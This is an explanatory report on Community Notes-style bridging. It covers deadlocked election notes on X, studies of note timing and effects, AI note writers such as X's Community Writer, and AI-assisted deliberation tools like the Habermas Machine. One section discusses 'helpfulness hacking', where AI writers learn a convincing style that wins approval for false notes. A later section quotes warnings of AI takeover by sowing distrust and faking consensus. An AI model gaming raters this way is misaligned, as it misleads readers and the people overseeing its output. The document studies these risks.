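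DiResta found 29 such posts with about 25 million views. Contributors wrote 51 notes correcting them, citing sources such as the county's official results, but X showed none of the notes. Bill Essayli, the Trump administration's US attorney in Los Angeles, reviewed the county's records and called the claim false. A fact-check listed by Poynter, a journalism institute, also traced it to the data lag.

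The notes had plenty of ratings. NoteTracker, a Toronto Metropolitan University dashboard that separates notes with few ratings from deadlocked ones, classified nearly all of these notes as "No Consensus." DiResta argues that when one party's supporters are determined to believe a claim, their disagreement can become a veto over basic facts.

DiResta chose this case because it went wrong, so it can't show how often such deadlocks happen. She downloaded the data on June 10, when X could still change the notes' status, but in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) she writes that none of them ever passed. It isn't clear why raters rejected them. Some may have believed the rumor, while others may have voted down any note on their own side's posts. Bad writing probably wasn't the reason, since dozens of attempts failed.

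### Plausible claims and missing raters

Accurate notes on vaccine claims can fail even without a political deadlock. Wack, Warren and Alam (2026), in *The Laziness of the Crowd*, collected 2,250 posts about vaccines on which contributors had proposed corrective notes between January 2024 and June 2025. They asked 382 Americans to rate how believable each claim was and how hard it would be to fact-check. Two people rated each post without seeing its notes.

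Posts that people rated easiest to check had a 9.3% chance of displaying a note, compared with 5.0% for the hardest. Contributors proposed about as many notes for hard claims as for easy ones, but the leading note received nearly 25 fewer ratings on the hardest claims than on the easiest. Most of that drop was in "helpful" ratings, and the number of "not helpful" ratings did not fall significantly. Raters seem to have left notes on hard claims unrated rather than disagreed with them.

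Claims that were hard to check were also more believable. Posts that were both hard to check and believable displayed a note only 4.6% of the time, so readers are least likely to see a correction on the claims most likely to fool them.

One possible explanation is that the hard claims were more often true. Wack and colleagues checked this with a language model that could search the web, and it did not rate the hard claims as significantly more likely to be true. However, the notes on them cited fewer sources, so some may have failed because they were weaker. The two people who rated each post agreed only slightly on its difficulty, which probably makes the measured effect smaller than the real one but also leaves difficulty poorly defined.

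"Laziness" is a harsh word for what the study found. Someone who can't judge a claim about vaccine trials and skips the note acts more responsibly than someone who guesses, but the note stays hidden whether people skip it out of laziness or caution.

### What can a late note still change?

Even notes that win agreement usually appear after most of the sharing is over. In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024), Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues found a median delay of 18.1 hours between a post and the display of its note. On average, these posts took only 6.25 hours to get half of the reposts they received in their first 36 hours.

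The agreement requirement causes only part of this delay. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that notes that reached helpful status in early 2025 did so a median of 4 hours 47 minutes after the note was submitted and 15 hours 17 minutes after the original post. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours before the first note and another 7.2 hours for the vote. More time seems to pass before anyone writes a note than while people rate it, which is one reason for interest in AI note writers.

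Slaughter and colleagues estimated how notes affect the posts they appear on. For each of 6,753 posts with a displayed note, they built a "synthetic control" from posts whose proposed notes never appeared. They weighted these posts so that their combined views, replies, likes and reposts closely matched the noted post's over time until its note appeared. They then used any gap that opened afterward as their estimate of the note's effect.

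The first two columns of figures are theirs. Dividing the second by the first gives the share of activity that would have come after the note, and the last column shows the rest.

| | Fall after the note appeared | Fall over the post's whole life | Activity before the note (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 45.7% | 11.4% | 75% |
| Likes | 43.5% | 13.0% | 70% |
| Replies | 22.9% | 7.3% | 68% |
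| Views | 14.0% | 5.7% | 59% |

The 46% fall in reposts applies only to the last quarter of a post's reposts. The average noted post had 1,975 reposts instead of an estimated 2,230, and still had 2.73 million views instead of 2.90 million.

Chuai and colleagues found a larger effect over a longer period, from October 2022 to June 2024. They compared the change in reposts after a note appeared with the change over the same hours on similar posts whose notes stayed hidden. Notes reduced later reposts by 62.0% on average. The effect grew from about 25% in the program's first month to about 70% after 21 months, which may partly explain why Slaughter and colleagues found a smaller effect in spring 2023. Users were also more likely to delete their posts when a note was displayed.

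Earlier notes prevent more reposts for two reasons. Notes reduced later reposts by 68.0% when they appeared four to eight hours after the post, compared with 46.1% when they took 20 to 24 hours. An earlier note also has more reposts left to prevent. A 62% reduction in later reposts lowers a post's total by 31% if half of its reposts are still to come, but by only 6% if a tenth are.

Both studies measured notes that had already won agreement, so they can't show what a note would have done on the Los Angeles posts. People who reject a correction when rating it may also ignore it when they read it under a post.

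Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, also found that longer delays significantly reduced a note's chance of reaching agreement. They found that 69% of posts with multiple notes had notes that disagreed about whether the post was misleading. People often use notes to argue with other notes, which gives raters more to read without adding corrections.

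### Meta's record

In September 2026, Meta announced more than 50,000 notes from 1.4 million contributors. Judging by an independent count, these had probably all been published. For *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 notes published on Facebook, Instagram and Threads between October 4 and November 3, and Meta confirmed an average of about 240 a day. At that rate, publishing 50,000 notes would take about seven months, and the American program had been publishing them for well over a year.

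About a quarter of the notes, 1,669, were about American politics. This count is approximate because Mantzarlis sorted the notes with a language model, and he agreed with it on 90% of those he reviewed by hand. Some of the political notes corrected politicians, whose posts Meta had not allowed its fact-checkers to flag. Notes on political posts can therefore win cross-group agreement, but many of the notes offered opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking a fact.

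The number of notes is a poor measure of how many false posts they reach. In Indicator's earlier comparison, notes covered only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that AFP's American bureau had debunked. The posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. Contributors may never have written notes on these posts, or raters may have rejected the notes they wrote. Outsiders can't tell which, because Meta publishes only successful notes.

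Fact-checkers' labels also had two advantages unrelated to agreement. Mündges points out that Meta's software could copy a label to duplicates of a debunked post, while each copy needs its own note. In the European Union, where the fact-checking program continues, Meta labeled more than 49 million pieces of content in 2025. That total counts every copy, so fact-checkers examined fewer claims than that, but readers do see the copies. A fact-checker's "false" rating also reduced a post's reach, whereas a note doesn't.

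### Could better scoring show more notes?

Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, propose a way to reach agreement with fewer ratings. Once X's formula has allowed for each rater's leniency and viewpoint, it gives everyone equal influence over a note's score. But some people's remaining ratings follow a note's quality closely, while others' are mostly noise. The new model adds a sensitivity score for each rater:

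predicted rating = overall average + rater leniency + (rater sensitivity × note quality) + (rater factor × note factor)

The software learns sensitivity from the ratings along with everything else. X's current model is the special case in which everyone's sensitivity is 1.

Suppose two people rate a note, and their ratings, adjusted for leniency and viewpoint, are 0.6 and −0.2. Without penalties, the current method averages them to get 0.2. If the first person has a sensitivity of 1.5 and the second 0.5, the new estimate is (1.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.2) / (1.5² + 0.5²), or 0.32, because the first rater is more informative and moves the score further.

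Goyal and colleagues tested the model on 45 million ratings of 365,000 notes from the six months before the 2024 American election. On notes with many ratings, it matched the current model's accuracy with 26–40% fewer ratings. It also reduced the effect of simulated attacks by coordinated raters.

Simpler fixes have drawbacks. A standard statistical method gives more weight to people whose ratings are predictable, which would favor partisans who always vote the same way. Goyal and colleagues also warn that adding viewpoint factors could make the model fit noise, because a typical rater scores fewer than 1% of notes. However, Andreou and Sirivianos found that a second factor improved predictions, which weakens this objection. The sensitivity score works with or without extra factors.

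In this test, "accuracy" means how close a note's score is to the score it would get from many more ratings, not whether the note is factually correct. The model also estimates each rater's quality from agreement among raters, so it could give less weight to someone who is right when most others are wrong.

Better scoring could help when ratings are scarce, although Goyal and colleagues did not test it on notes with very few ratings. X could also focus its requests for ratings on notes about hard claims, and preferably send them to people who know the subject. Neither change would do much for the Los Angeles notes, because they already had enough ratings and the new model still subtracts support that follows political lines.

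### Is silence the price of trust?

Defenders of bridging can reply that leaving some true corrections unpublished is worth it. A platform that displayed notes over one side's objections would again be deciding who is right, and many people already distrust anyone in that role. DiResta, despite her criticism, supports Community Notes partly because people who dismiss professional fact-checkers can see a correction from the crowd as legitimate. On this view, X's notes on scams and fake videos persuade both sides because X does not publish notes that only one side accepts.

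This is a good reason to be careful about lowering the threshold, but it rests on an untested prediction. Drolsbach and colleagues measured trust only in notes that had already reached helpful status. An experiment could show readers agreed notes mixed with accurate but deadlocked ones, then measure whether the mixture lowered their trust in the agreed notes.

The absence of a note may also mislead people, since fact-checks on some posts made participants in that study less suspicious of the rest. A reader who often sees notes on X could easily trust an election rumor more because it has none.

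The trust argument also doesn't justify making notes the only form of correction. Twitter introduced Birdwatch to supplement its other safeguards, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate, but Musk later cut the company's trust and safety staff. X could have left the Los Angeles notes hidden and still put a link to the county's official results under every post about the count. People convinced that the county was lying would probably have ignored the link, but other readers could have checked Pratt's total.

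## What changes when AI writes the notes?

AI note writers have been able to propose Community Notes on X since September 2, 2025, but only people can rate the notes. AI-written notes carry a label on the rating form and go through the same scoring algorithm as any other note. Li and colleagues supported this division of labor, arguing that people trust a note because of who approved it, not who drafted it.

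Extra writers can help most on posts that have no notes, which include most of the posts where users request one. AI writers can do much less when people have read a note and disagree about it. According to DiResta, AI writers also submitted notes on the false rumor about the Los Angeles vote count, and none of those appeared either.

### Drafting for a simulated jury

An early experiment, *Supernotes* (De, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), used AI to merge existing notes rather than research new ones. It started with posts that had several proposed notes, none of which had won agreement. For each post, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote 100 candidate notes that combined the existing ones without adding any links.

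A second model, trained on 2.1 million real ratings, then used the text of the post and the note, along with a rater's viewpoint and leniency, to predict how that person would rate each candidate. The researchers drew a random jury of raters, put their predicted ratings through the Community Notes formula, and kept the candidate with the highest note intercept. They also rejected candidates that were argumentative or speculative.

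The software draws each juror's vote at random using that juror's predicted odds. If each of 100 jurors has a 60% chance of finding a draft helpful, about 60 of them vote "helpful." Using each juror's likeliest vote would produce 100 "helpful" votes and make the draft look unanimously popular.

In the main test, 42 Americans, split evenly between left and right, compared these "Supernotes" with the best existing notes on 100 posts, without knowing which was which. They chose the Supernote 75.2% of the time. In a follow-up, 20 people preferred the Supernote to a randomly chosen draft 61.5% of the time, so the simulated jury improved the choice of draft.

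The researchers tested only posts where their model predicted that the Supernote would pass X's threshold of 0.40. When scored from the participants' actual ratings, the Supernotes averaged 0.32, compared with 0.24 for the existing notes. Part of the shortfall is probably because the formula lowers the scores of notes with few ratings, and these had about five each. But choosing the draft with the highest predicted score out of 100 also tends to favor drafts that the model has overrated. The experiment measured how helpful people found the notes and did not test their accuracy.

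### Quotas for AI writers

X's AI Note Writer interface lets outside developers run programs that find posts and propose notes. Miller and colleagues, who all work on Community Notes at X, describe its rules. Posts enter the system when users request a note or ask Grok whether a post is true. The smallest of four feeds has about 430 posts a day that several users have flagged. The largest has about 24,400 a day, including posts with only one sign that something may be wrong.

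A new AI writer first submits 50 trial notes, which software checks for broken links, abuse and opinionated language. After that, its daily limit depends on its hit rate, which is the number of its recent notes rated "Helpful" minus the number rated "Not Helpful", divided by the total number of its recent notes. For example, a writer with 16 "Helpful" notes and 4 "Not Helpful" ones among its last 100 has a hit rate of 12%, which allows up to 110 notes a day. The limit reaches its maximum of 500 at a hit rate of 20%.

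Human writers don't face this test. Among human-written notes with enough ratings to count, 10.4% end up "Helpful" and 9.0% "Not Helpful." An AI writer with the same record would have a hit rate of 1.4% (10.4% minus 9.0%) and could submit only five notes a day.

### X's own writer

X itself is the biggest user of the interface, through a program called the Community Writer. The program first uses a model to predict whether a post will receive a helpful note, based on the post's text, its author's history and how people have reacted to the post. On the largest feed, the model lets only 17% of posts through.

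Two versions of Grok then research each remaining post, and each version writes up to three drafts. X trained one version further on Community Notes data to write notes people find helpful. A classifier picks the best draft from each version. Other models reject drafts that raters seem unlikely to approve, that resemble recent failures, or whose sources don't match the picture or video in the post.

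After the program submits a note, it checks the ratings from people on the left, in the center and on the right every 60 seconds, and withdraws the note if it seems unlikely to succeed. In clear cases it can do this after only three ratings. This saves raters' time, but it may also let people block a note with a few hostile early ratings.

In June 2026 the Community Writer produced about 240,000 drafts and submitted about 40,000. About 3,600 submissions, or 9%, reached helpful status. These made up 52% of the notes X showed that month, while the program's notes used 22% of the ratings. Everyone else's notes needed almost four times as many ratings per note shown.

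Some of this efficiency comes from the choice of posts. The first model learned from posts that had received helpful notes, so it will tend to give low scores to posts on subjects where raters usually deadlock. On the largest feed, it filtered out about a quarter of the posts on which people wrote helpful notes.

The program is also fast. Half of the posts in the largest feed reach it within about three hours of being published, and a tenth within nine minutes. When the Community Writer and someone else both proposed notes on a post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time, not counting notes it later withdrew.

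### Do raters prefer AI notes?

For *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an R Street Institute study, Purnell (2026) compared 31,464 notes by 24 AI accounts with 392,451 human notes from September 2025 through March 2026. The AI notes were twice as likely to reach helpful status. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Here, the human notes reached helpful status more often.

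| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| **All notes (Purnell)** | | |
| Reached helpful status | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| "Helpful" as a share of notes rated "Helpful" or "Not Helpful" | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Ratings used per note shown | 304 | 908 |
| **Notes on the same posts (Li and Bakker)** | | |
| Reached helpful status | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Average score from people who rated every note on the post | 0.21 | 0.18 |

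The choice of posts probably explains much of the difference. AI writers can choose only from posts that users have already flagged. On the flagged posts in Li and Bakker's study, human notes succeeded twice as often as human notes in general. Some of the AI writers' success in Purnell's comparison therefore comes from working on easier posts.

Li and Bakker's raw figures, on the other hand, understate how well the AI notes did. Their program had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so the human notes usually came first and collected more ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71% of the comparisons were ties, and the AI note won 54% of the rest.

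The political pattern matters more for bridging. In Li and Bakker's model, the AI notes' advantage on a 0-to-1 scale is about 0.10 among centrist and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Their conclusion that AI notes do better across the political spectrum is technically correct, but right-leaning raters barely preferred them.

Purnell prefers to judge quality by the second row of the table because it leaves out notes with too few ratings. But that row also leaves out notes that many people rated without agreeing. Only about a fifth of the AI notes received a verdict of "Helpful" or "Not Helpful," so the 88.8% is weak evidence about the rest. The measure also favors writers that withdraw notes as soon as the ratings turn bad, as the Community Writer does.

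Raters in both studies often considered AI notes unnecessary. In Li and Bakker's study, 37% of the critical ratings on AI notes included this complaint, compared with 26% for human notes. Their program sometimes corrected jokes or opinions as if they were factual claims.

### When people correct the draft

In February 2026, X started a different experiment, Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note and contributors help improve it. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* quotes X's promise that "you can watch it get better in real time."

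Grok drafts a collaborative note when an experienced writer with a good record requests one. Other contributors rate the draft and can suggest changes, and Grok decides whether to write a new version. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers every collaborative note up to May 5, 2026. The data include 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts, with 211,850 ratings and suggestions.

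Grok was most likely to accept criticism of sources (38% of such suggestions) and editorial changes (31%). It accepted only 1% of suggestions that expressed a moral or personal opinion. In about 5% of all suggestions, people objected to the use of AI in Community Notes at all.

The last version of a note scored higher on average than the first, and notes with more revisions improved more. Clear gains of about 0.08 points each followed three kinds of accepted suggestions: challenges to the draft's main claim, comments on whether the post needed a note, and improvements to wording or format. Suggestions with a link or other checkable evidence did not do significantly better than those without. Suggestions from people with extreme viewpoints led to smaller gains.

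Some of the improvement may be due to chance. X is more likely to replace a version that has bad ratings, and a note with unusually bad ratings will often get better ones the next time even if the text is no better. The comparison of different suggestions is more reliable because it accounts for each version's starting score, but it covers only 285 revisions.

Despite the feedback, only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes over the same period. The main problem seems to be a lack of ratings. A note generally needs at least ten ratings to reach helpful status, but the median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, while the median was 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human notes.

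X makes this shortage worse by treating each version as a new note. Only 41% of the people who rated the first version also rated the second, and by the fifth version only 22% did. De and colleagues suggest carrying earlier ratings forward, using people who rated both versions to estimate how much opinions have changed. That would probably help more than better drafts. Collaborative notes could be especially useful because 76.5% of the posts they covered had no other proposed note.

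### More agreeable or more accurate?

An AI trained on past ratings learns what raters approve of, which may include a confident tone and a respectable link even when the note is wrong. Li and colleagues warned of such "helpfulness hacking" before X allowed AI writers. They also expected notes to become bland as AI writers settled on a style that offends nobody. The danger grows if X trains its models on its community's ratings, as Li and colleagues propose.

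The training makes the displayed notes less accurate only if it raises the approval rate of false notes by a larger factor than that of true ones. Suppose an AI submits 1,000 notes, 50 of them false, and raters approve 10% of the true notes and 2% of the false ones. X then shows 95 true notes and one false one. If training doubles both approval rates, X shows 190 true notes and two false ones, and the error rate stays at about 1%. But if training produces a more convincing style that raises the approval rate of false notes to 10% and leaves the rate for true notes unchanged, X shows 95 true notes and five false ones, and the error rate rises to 5%.

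The studies of AI notes so far have not measured this, because they all judge notes by their ratings. Li and Bakker's data offer some hints. Raters were more likely to praise AI notes than human notes for good sources (58% versus 51%) and less likely to criticize them as argumentative or biased (15% versus 22%), but they called both incorrect about as often. Better sources should reduce errors, although a note can still misdescribe a good source.

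Raters catch some obvious mistakes. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes two AI notes that raters blocked. One claimed that Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021, without mentioning his second term, and the other called him a private citizen. An AI also wrote the false draft about the "No Kings" protests, and later corrected itself.

A subtler mistake would be harder to catch, especially if it affected many notes. A model could repeat the same false claim in hundreds of notes, while a mistaken person might write only a few. Raters may also use Grok to check a note that Grok wrote, so raters on both sides could pick up the same error. Some contributors already rely on Grok, which 2.6% of the human-written notes in Li and Bakker's sample cited as a source.

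X's program partly protects against this by checking whether a source contains the picture or video that a note says it does, which tests evidence instead of approval. X could extend this by having people who have not seen the ratings check a random sample of displayed AI notes, then using the results in training.

### Six accounts run by X

Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reported that eight AI accounts had written 50.3% of all displayed notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. The article attributed this power to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers," but X was running most of the dominant accounts. According to *Briefing* (DiResta, 2026), co-written with Indicator's journalists, this became clear only when X's engineers published their paper and code that fall. In September, six accounts powered by the Community Writer wrote more than 90% of all AI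 notes and 55% of all notes with helpful status.

Community Notes was supposed to take decisions about misinformation away from X, but DiResta and her co-authors argue that the company has now taken much of that power back. Miller and colleagues reply that the Community Writer uses only the public interface, follows the same rules as every other AI writer, and cannot publish anything without human approval. X has also released the Community Writer's code and a list of its accounts.

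Human approval limits X's power, since a partisan note from the company would still need support from raters on both sides. But raters can only choose among the notes they are given, and X's program now has a large influence over which posts get a note and which facts and sources that note includes.

The argument about equal rules is weaker, because the same rules can favor a company with more resources. X can use Grok and its own data for free, while outsiders have to pay. DiResta built an AI writer for the 2026 midterms and found that government websites often block bots. She also found that election officials often post explanations on X or Facebook, where her program can't easily read them. X's terms also forbid using its content to train or fine-tune a foundation model, so outsiders apparently can't train a model on Community Notes the way X trained Grok.

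Feed access adds to X's lead. An AI writer needs at least 100 more "Helpful" notes than "Not Helpful" ones over 90 days to use the largest feed or see ratings in real time. Other AI writers submit 64% of their notes from the smallest feed, where the median post is ten hours old, compared with three hours in the largest. A writer with few notes therefore tends to reach posts late, which makes it harder to earn access to newer ones.

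A large advantage in quality doesn't seem to explain why X's notes dominate. Counting the ones it withdraws, about 9% reach helpful status, a rate similar to that of other leading AI writers and lower than that of some of the most prolific people. Miller and colleagues report that the Community Writer has the highest success rate of any group, but only after they exclude most notes with too few ratings.

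X could reduce its advantage without slowing down its own program by giving approved outside writers free access to Grok's search and letting new outside writers try the largest feed with a small quota. This would cost money, but it would make X's claim of equal treatment more convincing.

### Will volunteers keep writing and rating?

Li and colleagues also feared that AI would produce more notes than people could rate. So far, AI notes do not seem to have made the backlog much worse. About 88% of notes are still at "Needs More Ratings," a share that Indicator says has been fairly stable for three years. Quotas and the withdrawal of weak notes have probably helped. But in June 2026, 54% of the notes with that status had fewer than ten ratings and so had no real chance of appearing.

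The effect on human writers is less clear. X's Keith Coleman told Indicator that people "clearly value" AI notes. Miller and colleagues say that AI adds to human work instead of replacing it. In June, 42% of the posts with a helpful note had proposed notes only from AI, 30% only from humans and 28% from both. They interpret the 42% as posts where people were satisfied with the AI's note and saw no need to write another. The 42% could also include posts where nobody would have written a note, or where someone would have written a good one if the AI had not written one first.

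Purnell found that people kept proposing about 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month through March 2026, while AI notes grew from 93 in September to more than 8,000 in February. This supports the view that AI was not replacing people at that stage, but the Community Writer has grown a lot since then.

Later figures suggest that the number of displayed notes written by people fell by at least 16%, though this is a rough estimate from two sources that cover slightly different periods. By September 2026, X was showing 86% more notes a day than just before it admitted AI writers. That is 186 notes for every 100 it had shown before, all of which came from outside the AI program. If X's own accounts wrote 55% of the 186, or about 102, everyone else wrote about 84. On this estimate, AI added far more notes than people stopped contributing.

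AI may not have caused that fall. Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI* had already found that fewer new writers were coming back to write a second note. Indicator suspected that people keep writing when X publishes their notes. If so, an AI that writes the first note on most posts could speed up the decline by leaving volunteers fewer chances to get published.

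Losing writers could also mean losing raters, since the same people often do both. Among those who rated collaborative notes, 83% had already earned the right to write their own notes. X can make up for lost writers with more Grok drafts, but its rules do not let AI fill in for raters. X could measure how serious the problem is by keeping AI writers off a random sample of posts and counting the helpful notes people write there.

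## What do proposals for AI-assisted public reasoning take from bridging?

X's AI note writers work on one platform, but some people worried about the dangers of AI want to use bridging far more widely. They expect societies to handle powerful AI better if opponents can agree on basic facts and priorities. Some of their proposals involve only finding statements that opposing groups will accept, while others also involve checking the evidence behind a claim.

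### Community Notes as a defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, analyzed the Community Notes algorithm in a 2023 blog post and liked that outsiders could check its decisions. Later that year he included Community Notes in a wider program for technology. According to Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, his essay *My techno-optimism* praised both Community Notes and prediction markets, in which people bet on future events.

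Buterin calls the program "d/acc," short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He wants to speed up technology that protects people, such as air filters and open-source vaccines, more than technology that helps attackers. He also wants defenses that do not rely on an elite to decide what is true. Bridging fits because it selects information by a public rule instead of an editor's judgment. In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin writes that Community Notes and Polis are based on very similar ideas, with Community Notes suited to highly adversarial settings and Polis to more cooperative ones.

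In his account, AI adds little to either tool and is mainly a threat. Bitcoinist quotes his warning that an AI takeover could happen partly because "it convinces us to distrust each other." People who can still see what their opponents accept would be harder to divide. But an AI that could turn people against each other could probably also run the fake accounts that produce synthetic consensus, so the tools would need protection from it too.

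AI safety researchers made the criticism Buterin found most compelling. They argue that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, there is no time to build all these defenses, so governments must also slow down the dangerous work. Rather than rely on better public reasoning alone, Buterin proposes legal liability for harm done by AI and, if that proves too weak, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Bridging might help a public decide whether to use such a mechanism but can't replace it.

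### "Community notes for everything"

Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, published five proposals in *Design Sketches* (2025). The first, "community notes for everything," is a browser tool that would show short notes beside misleading claims anywhere on the internet. As on X, a note would appear only if a large consensus of readers would find it helpful.

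AI would write the notes and predict whether readers would approve of them. A note could then appear before anyone had voted, unlike on X, and readers' later reactions would serve as a check. Forethought estimates a cost of one to ten cents per post, which is trivial for a post with thousands of readers. It expects getting people to adopt and trust the tool to be harder.

The predictions would have to be very accurate. Suppose AI writes 1,000 notes and 100 of them would win agreement, which is close to the success rate of human notes on X. A classifier that judges 90% of each group correctly would approve 90 of those 100 notes, but also 90 of the other 900. Half of the displayed notes would then lack the agreement that is supposed to justify displaying them. For 90% of the displayed notes to have that agreement, the classifier could wrongly approve only about 1% of the notes that wouldn't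 win it.

Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from changes in how public figures behave, much as Ovadya did with feeds. When people usually catch and punish lies, public figures do best by being honest and most public information is reliable, but when nobody expects honesty, they gain by lying. Forethought thinks AI could push societies toward either condition, and that the honest one is safer because it makes it harder to gain power by manipulation and easier to notice which actions risk a catastrophe. This argument about incentives is reasonable, but it depends on readers caring about the notes, and *Design Sketches* does not test whether they do.

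The Future of Life Foundation has paid people to build such tools. It announced its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. The 2025 program offered $25,000–50,000 for 12 weeks of work on tools for "coordination and epistemics." The foundation said this kind of work could be decisive in averting existential risk. The program's aims are broader than bridging. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, the foundation's researcher Oly Sourbut discussed collective fact-checking, scenario planning and standards for honest AI reasoning. According to a comment on Forethought's newsletter, several fellows' projects have continued, some with the foundation's support.

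### How the Habermas Machine drafts a group statement

The Habermas Machine, built by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, writes new texts, whereas Polis and Community Notes choose among texts that somebody has already written. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, a paper in Science.

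In the experiments, groups of about five people in the United Kingdom considered three questions in an hour, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, without speaking to one another. Each person wrote a private opinion, 65 words long on average, and the machine returned several draft statements for the group. Members ranked the drafts and wrote criticisms of the winner. The machine then produced revised drafts. Members ranked these and then chose between the original winner and the winning revision.

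To decide which drafts to show, the machine holds a simulated election:

1. A language model writes many candidate statements, for example 32, from the members' opinions.
2. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, based on what that member wrote.
3. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks the winner.

The rule satisfies independence of clones, so several nearly identical drafts don't split the vote and let a different one win. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a 2026 follow-up by Tessler and others, gives as an example the Schulze method, which always elects the draft that beats every other draft in head-to-head votes, if there is one.

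This isn't a bridging rule. Suppose that the model predicts these rankings for a group of five:

| | Three members | Two members |
|---|---|---|
| Draft X | 1st | 3rd |
| Draft Y | 2nd | 1st |
| Draft Z | 3rd | 2nd |

X beats both Y and Z by three votes to two, so the Schulze method elects it, even though two members rank it last. A rule that judged each draft by its lowest ranking, much as Remesh uses the lowest approval rate, would choose Y. Under the Schulze method, any protection for the minority therefore has to come from the drafts and criticisms. According to the follow-up essay, designers could change the voting rule to give minorities more weight, and an earlier version of the system tried a rule that considered only the most dissatisfied member.

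### What the experiments found

The experiments had 5,734 participants in total. Most came from an online recruitment platform, but *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review of AI in deliberation, wrongly describes them all as a representative sample.

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and making one member of each the mediator. The mediators were trained and could earn a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred, but they were not professionals. Group members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words to 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in how fairly the machine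 and the mediators summarized the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

The lead over amateurs is modest. The machine's speed matters more, since it took seconds where people needed several minutes.

The criticisms helped. In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 people in total, members preferred the revised statement 64–68% of the time. To test whether people simply like whatever comes after more effort, the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote criticisms but the machine wrote some drafts without using them. Members still ranked the drafts that used the criticisms higher.

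Members also moved closer together. The researchers used a group agreement index, the percentage of members on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other, so an 80–20 split scores 60. The index rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person changing sides to turn a 3–2 split into 4–1 raises it by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one such change for every five group discussions. People who only read and rated each other's opinions did not converge.

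However, the AI may not have caused this convergence. In an exploratory analysis, members converged about as much in rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement. This suggests that a good summary brings people together whether a human or an AI writes it.

The statements still reflected minority opinions. The researchers used a text model to place each opinion and statement on a line between the two sides of the question. On average, 29% of a group's members were in the minority, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. But people moved toward the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29–32% of the rounds that began with a disagreement, and the minority grew in 20–26%.

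Finally, 200 people chosen to represent the British population discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. The share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and the share who wanted easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused the shifts.

Later experiments have tested AI mediators on other tasks, with mixed results. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) compared AI with novice human mediators. The AI was significantly better at reducing negative emotion and suggested more trade-offs, but there was only marginal evidence that it helped people reach better deals. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three decided how to allocate money to charities. Average satisfaction was 4.5 with or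 without an AI facilitator, and people felt about equally heard.

### Common ground between Israelis and Palestinians

From April to July 2024, Konya and colleagues applied bridging and language models to the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, working with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of peacebuilding organizations. They treated Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel as three sides. Around 100 people in total first took part in separate dialogues, one for each side, and about 120 then took part in a joint dialogue.

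The first dialogues were meant to build enough trust for the joint one. Each side listed "red lines" that it would not cross and others that it would not accept the other side crossing. For example, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza ruled out calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews had separately said they would not talk of deporting Palestinians.

In every dialogue, participants wrote responses on Remesh and voted on some of each other's, and software estimated the missing votes. Konya and colleagues selected responses that scored well on either the approval rate in the least approving group or a version of the Community Notes model. OpenAI's GPT-4 models merged these into a short list of statements, keeping people's own phrases where possible. Native speakers and reviewers from the different sides checked the wording. All participants then voted on the finished statements,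 and the researchers counted only real votes.

The joint dialogue produced ten statements intended for the outside world. These are six of them:

| Statement (shortened) | Addressed to | Lowest agreement on any side |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize both peoples' right to self-determination | Residents | 96% |
| Include civil society in peacebuilding talks | World leaders | 94% |
| Condemn violence and promote human dignity | Residents | 93% |
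| Immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | World leaders | 92% |
| Recognize both sides' trauma | World leaders | 90% |
| End the occupation and settlement expansion | Residents | 84% |

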